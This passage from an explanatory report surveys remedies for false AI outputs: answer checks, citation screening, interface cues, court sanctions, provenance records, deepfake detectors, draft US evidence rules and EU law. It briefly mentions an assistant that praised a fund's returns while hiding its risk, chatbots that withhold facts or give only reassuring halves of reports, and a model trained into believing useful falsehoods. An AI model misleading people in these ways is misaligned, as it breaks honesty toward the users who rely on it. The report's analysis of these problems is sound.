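Penalising wrong answers in benchmarks would remove one reason for developers to prefer models that guess, but customers may still choose the product that always gives an answer. Abstention also does little to stop people using AI outputs to support a story or avoid the facts. The campaigner could ask a different chatbot, and the head of highways might welcome a reply that the system has no information, because he could repeat it at the meeting.

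### Checking an answer before anyone sees it

A developer can run a separate check on each answer, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two signals that such a check can use. One is disagreement among repeated answers. Suppose a program asks the council's chatbot ten times when the bridge last had an inspection. Seven answers give 2019, two give 2018 and one reports no record. The spread of these answers, known as their entropy, is

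H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

H would be zero if all ten agreed and about 1.10 if they were split equally among three groups, so 0.80 is a warning. The program can calculate H without any documents, but it misses any error that the model makes every time.

The other signal is the share of an answer's claims that documents support. If a program splits an answer into four claims and finds support for three, the score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.85, that answer would go to a person for review. Raising the threshold catches more errors but delays more correct answers, and Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that organisations should record why they chose their threshold.

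#### When the sources are false

Web search roughly halved the hallucinations of Claude Opus 4.5 in the test by Fan and colleagues, but a search can return false documents.

In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on false claims backed by fabricated evidence, such as invented expert statements. They used GPT-4.1 to write the evidence and revise it until it no longer conflicted with widely known facts. The models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On average, the evidence raised their belief in false claims by 93 per cent. GPT-5's rating of the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. In 29 per cent of cases, the models replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice.

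Part of that shift is reasonable, since apparently sound evidence for a claim should make anyone believe the claim more. The models also rated only the evidence they received, whereas a product with live search might find reports that contradict it. Wan and colleagues reduced the shift by having another model first judge whether someone had written the evidence to deceive. That could help against propaganda but would probably do less against an invented inspection or reference, because nobody meant it to deceive.

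#### Automatic citation checks

Citations are easier to check than most claims because they name a document. A program can check them at three levels, and the court cases described earlier show which errors each level would catch.

| What the program checks | What it would have caught | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the name and number match a real case | *El Gendi v Camden*, whose number belonged to a case about business rates | A real case that does not support the point |
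| Whether the quoted words appear in the judgment | The fabricated quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd* | The same claim without quotation marks |
| Whether the judgment supports the claim | The corrected brief's use of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* | A one-sided selection of genuine cases |

A program can check case names and quotations with a simple search, which works well if the database is complete. Checking whether a case supports the claim it is cited for requires interpreting the judgment, so a language model doing this can make its own mistakes. Checking individual citations would not stop a writer from leaving out every case that goes against her, as someone with a fixed conclusion is likely to do.

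### Interfaces that make people stop

If a model gives a false answer, the design of the interface may still lead the user to question it. General warnings have worked poorly, as the studies of medical students and BCG's consultants showed.

Expressing doubt about a particular answer works better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such wording can help only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

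Developers can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. At Microsoft Research, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose between cars using either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Highlighting the model's confidence in colour helped them notice its errors.

Links to sources are useful mainly because they make checking cheaper. In the earlier example, a £20 check was worth only £9 to a lawyer who would bear little of the loss. If a link to the relevant paragraph cut the cost to £2, she would have a financial reason to check. But many people don't open links. In an experiment by Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025), people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

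A more forceful design makes people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation, but they rated these designs least favourably. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and Shaw and Nave found that such people already resist faulty advice more often.

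All these designs are meant for users who want to know whether the answer is wrong. The campaigner doesn't particularly want to find out, and the head of highways already knew what was in the inspection file, so a link to it would not have helped.

### Duties to disclose and to verify

Courts can require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, to verify what they file, or both. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Lawyers in American federal courts already have a duty to make reasonable enquiries before they sign a filing, whatever tools they used.

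Disclosure helps a judge or an opponent decide what to check, but it only works if lawyers know they used AI, and Ayinde's barrister said she might not have known. Anyone who wants to hide AI use can also leave the form blank. A duty to verify avoids both problems because it applies to every citation, including any that a person made up or miscopied. Under the Delaware ruling, a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal or a program.

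#### Have sanctions slowed the cases?

The counts give little sign that sanctions have reduced the number of cases. Vaquill's count for lawyers in the United States grew by about 17 entries a month in 2025 and 39 a month in 2026 up to early October. Growth has slowed, from a roughly fifteenfold rise between 2024 and 2025 to a little more than a doubling since. But the counts have the weaknesses described earlier, and there may have been even more cases without sanctions.

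The usual penalty is too small to make checking worthwhile by itself. About 27 per cent of the lawyers' entries record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Take a lawyer whose unchecked brief has a 45 per cent chance of containing a false citation, and suppose that half of such briefs end up in the database, which is probably too high. If $3,000 is a typical payment, she can expect to pay

0.45 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $180

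Checking 30 citations at $25 each would cost her $750. Lost clients, a referral to a regulator and lasting embarrassment may worry her more than the fine. Professional discipline also doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, and they account for most of the American entries. Judges can still dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs.

Sanctions can address evasion, which better software cannot. A lawyer's duty of candour covers what he tells the court after someone finds an error, and the US Justice Department's ethics office relied on that duty in the case of the supposedly mistaken draft.

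#### References in papers and commissioned reports

A journal can screen references by looking up each one in a database of published work. Fabricated references are rare in finished papers, so most of the references flagged would be genuine. GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 4,841 conference papers. If each paper had 50 references and the check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine ones, it would flag about 2,400 genuine references along with the 100 fabricated ones. That is still only about one query for every two papers, and an author can settle most queries by sending a link or a copy.

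Clients who commission reports can put similar checks in the contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that government buyers can use to make suppliers disclose their use of AI. A buyer could also ask for copies of every cited source and hold back the last payment until someone has examined a sample. If one reference in ten is false, opening 20 at random gives a chance of

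1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

of finding at least one. The Australian department would not have had to depend on an academic who happened to know a colleague's books.

These checks would expose invented support for a conclusion the client already favoured, but not a report that cited real studies from only one side. A client who wants that conclusion has little reason to ask for studies from the other side.

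### Provenance records

A provenance record lets people check where a file came from without relying on how it looks. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add signed entries that list later changes. A viewer's program recalculates the code, which won't match the signed one if the file has changed without a new entry.

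A valid provenance record shows which device or company signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen or a staged event. Signing can also fail. Nikon revoked its certificates in September 2025 after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

More people can now sign their pictures because Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach provenance records to photographs. But the records often disappear or stay hidden once people share a file. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. A California law passed that year requires large platforms to make such data available to users from January 2027.

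Provenance records are one of the few measures that help against false denials. If the resident's phone had signed her video of the crack, the head of highways would have had trouble calling it fake. But widespread signing also makes unsigned recordings easier to dismiss, as the deniability calculation showed.

### Detectors and trained eyes

Detectors can check files without such records by looking for statistical traces of AI generation. They often do worse on new material than on the collections used to develop them. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on a standard measure than they had on older test sets, although commercial products did better. Advertised accuracy can also be misleading. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which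 had advertised its text detector as 98 per cent accurate. According to the commission, independent tests had found it 53 per cent accurate on general writing.

People are not reliable at telling real material from AI-made material. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into real and AI-made. They did slightly worse than chance. They tended to accept fake images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training made no difference, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

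*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of brief training with no training in a study of 1,200 Americans. Each person then judged ten fake images and five real ones. Without training, people recognised 61.3 per cent of the fakes. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and wrong shadows, raised this by 7.5 percentage points, and the same tips with example pictures raised it by 13. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the untrained group.

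It is less clear what the training did to trust in real images. People who saw the example pictures recognised 80 per cent of the real images, compared with 84 per cent of those without training. That difference could be due to chance, but the study could not rule out a harmful drop either. If it is real, the training raises overall accuracy only when the share of fakes, f, satisfies

13f > 4(1 − f)

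so that f is above about 24 per cent. Two-thirds of the images in the experiment were fake. In a feed where nine in ten pictures are genuine, the same training could cause more mistakes than it prevented. It could also help the head of highways, whose reply to the video depends on viewers who are ready to doubt real footage.

The tips will also become less useful, because newer generators make fewer of the errors they describe. The training helped people tell images apart, and three of the five kinds, including the one with example pictures, also made people less willing to share fakes they had recognised, but this effect had also disappeared after two weeks.

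### Proposed American evidence rules

The committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts has written one rule for evidence that a party openly presents as AI-generated, and another for recordings that may be deepfakes. Neither is in force. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Jesse Furman, 2026) contains both drafts and the committee's reasons for holding them back.

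#### Testimony about what an AI concluded

A police officer who doesn't know how a face-recognition program works might testify that it matched the defendant. If an expert gave that opinion, the judge would examine the method behind it, but no federal rule clearly requires this when the officer only reports the program's result. Draft Rule 707 would require the side offering the output to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. That would usually take an expert, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate.

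The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025 and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, received more than 70 written responses. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Others disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but decided not to republish it before consulting technology experts.

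The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what somebody told them outside court. As Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) explains, he would extend the rule to statements by AI, so that an officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had named the culprit. Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some hearsay is. The committee thinks hearsay law is unlikely to apply as it stands, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin would avoid that difficulty by changing the definition of hearsay.

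#### Claims that a recording is fake

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with the liar's dividend more directly. Someone who claims a recording was made by AI would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not, a higher standard than usual.

A bare denial would therefore have no effect under this rule. The committee's draft note adds that judges can already stop lawyers from arguing that no recording can be trusted. It cites a case in which a court overturned a verdict for the defendant because counsel had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

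Much depends on what counts as enough evidence of fabrication. If an alert from a single detector is enough, Ali's results suggest that a lawyer who tried several detectors could often force the owner of a genuine recording to meet the higher standard. According to the draft note, testimony from somebody with knowledge of the recording would not ordinarily be enough at this stage. A bystander with an unsigned video might then need an expert she can't afford.

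Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would require a "specific, articulable basis" for the challenge, which sounds easier to provide. They would make technical screening, provenance and expert help routine parts of the inquiry, with no single tool being decisive. A lower threshold for a challenge would catch more fakes but would also make false denials easier. Their study found errors in both directions, so it does not show where to set the threshold.

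#### Where the drafts stand

The committee sees little present need for a deepfake rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure leaves out any fakes that nobody challenged.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule is necessary, according to the advocacy group LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* reported in May 2026 that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

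Canada has moved further. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that an Ontario committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November. The Canadian Judicial Council has also published non-binding guidance for judges. According to the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. She cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

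### What European and American law require

#### European duties in December 2026

Several European Union laws regulate false AI outputs, but each covers only some of the harm. The GDPR's duty of accuracy already applies, though only to information about living people.

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency rules were scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, label synthetic material in a machine-readable form, and disclose deepfakes. Disclosing that a chatbot wrote an answer does not show whether the answer is true.

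The Act's explicit duty of accuracy covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that help judges research facts and law. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses does not usually count as high-risk. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the duties have applied since the original date, but they may have been postponed.

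The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. Compensation covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover a lost refund like Moffatt's or a damaged reputation. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so companies may argue that the directive doesn't cover bad advice from a chatbot, such as advice to eat bromide, and courts have yet to decide this.

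#### American rules

The United States has no comparable general law on AI. Injured people rely on state law, including defamation law, while the Federal Trade Commission acts against businesses that deceive consumers. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

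That law would deny the council one excuse if someone in California sued it over a similar bridge. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly to blame. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some jurors who could no longer blame the AI blamed the victim instead, so removing the excuse may not always help the victim.

#### The argument against relying on accuracy

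Li, Yi and Chen criticise the accuracy rules in European data protection law and in other European laws, including the AI Act. They cite guidance from data protection authorities in Sweden and other countries that recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review to reduce hallucinations. Under what they call the "accuracy paradox", a more accurate system encourages blind trust, which makes people easier to mislead through emphasis or flattery and may leave them with a narrower range of views. They consider American law more flexible but say it has no coherent protection against these harms.

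The paradox is plausible. In the earlier example of legal citations, a more accurate model led to a less reliable brief, though only because the lawyer's attention dropped sharply. Li, Yi and Chen want developers to express uncertainty and draw on a wider range of sources, and they want the law to give users more power and transparency. They do not suggest making models less accurate, which would be a poor remedy.

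Their description of the law is also a little too narrow. The AI Act bans some deliberately manipulative techniques whether or not what the system says is true. Consumer law in both places can cover paltering, since a business may break it by leaving out an important fact or presenting true facts deceptively. The assistant that praised an investment fund's past returns and hid its risk could therefore get its company into legal trouble. These rules mostly concern dealings between businesses and consumers, so they do little about a campaigner's leaflet or a council's answer to a resident.

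### A standard of truthfulness for AI

A more ambitious idea is to regulate AI statements on any subject. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that the AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One kind of body would judge disputed statements, and another would certify systems as truthful. The industry could set up these bodies itself, or governments could require them by law.

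The standard does not depend on whether anyone intended to deceive or suffered harm. Proving harm would mean tracing events long after the statement, and could miss people who never learned they had been misled. Suppose the acceptable risk of error were 10 per cent and estimates from good current models gave a 60 per cent chance that the Mill Road sentence is false. The council's chatbot would have failed the standard as soon as it produced the sentence, before the clerk read it. The acceptable risk could fall as models improved.

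Evans and colleagues also explain why they would test whether a system states only what is true (truthfulness) rather than only what it believes (honesty). If developers rewarded a system for useful falsehoods but punished it for contradicting its own beliefs, it might come to believe the falsehoods, and the Bullshit Index would not detect the change.

#### Who decides what is true

Whoever judges the statements may be wrong or under political control. Evans and colleagues warn that a body with this role could become a tool for propaganda or censorship, or could entrench today's mistakes. To reduce these risks, they suggest targeting only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unorthodox theories, not binding judges too closely to earlier rulings, and leaving human speech alone.

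Those safeguards work best for claims that anyone can check. Two people with opposite politics can agree that the inspection file is empty, but they may never agree on whether the council wastes money. A standard that covered that question would give political groups a reason to seek control of the body that applies it. Governments have already begun to set such standards. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The political influence of such an order depends on who interprets those words.

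A narrow standard that covers only false statements is safer, but it misses more. It would not cover a chatbot that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square or one that describes only the reassuring half of an inspection report, because neither says anything false. The proposal would mainly protect people who rely on what AI systems tell them.

### Which measures reach which uses

The same is true of most of the measures here. Of the twelve in the table, eleven directly address reliance and three directly address evasive use. None directly addresses narrative use, though several would remove some of the false material that supports a story. In the documented cases, the people who exposed such material usually either had a reason to oppose the story, like the council's solicitor in Ayinde's case, or had first-hand knowledge, like the Dutch police.

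| Measure | Reliance | Narrative use | Evasive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Yes: fewer false answers | Partly: removes some support | No: may supply an excuse |
| Retrieval and citation checks | Yes: catch many invented facts and sources | Partly: miss one-sided selection | No |
| Expressed doubt and links to passages | Yes: help users who want to check | No | No |
| Verification duties and sanctions | Yes: someone must check | Partly: deter invented support | Partly: the duty of candour applies |
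| Reference screening and contract terms | Yes: expose invented sources | Partly: miss one-sided selection | No |
| Detectors and training to spot fakes | Yes: some gain, with many errors | Partly: may reduce sharing for a time | No: can add to doubt about real evidence |
| Provenance records | Yes: show where a file came from | No | Yes: protect signed recordings, but may weaken unsigned ones |
| Draft Rule 707 (not in force) | Yes: tests AI output before a jury hears it | No | No |
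| Draft Rule 901(c) (not in force) | Yes: keeps out likely fakes | No | Yes: blocks bare denials in court |
| European accuracy duties and product liability | Yes: correction or compensation for some harms | No | No |
| California's bar on blaming autonomous AI | No | No | Yes: removes one defence |
| Truthfulness standards (a proposal) | Yes: target negligent falsehoods | Partly: miss true but misleading support | No |
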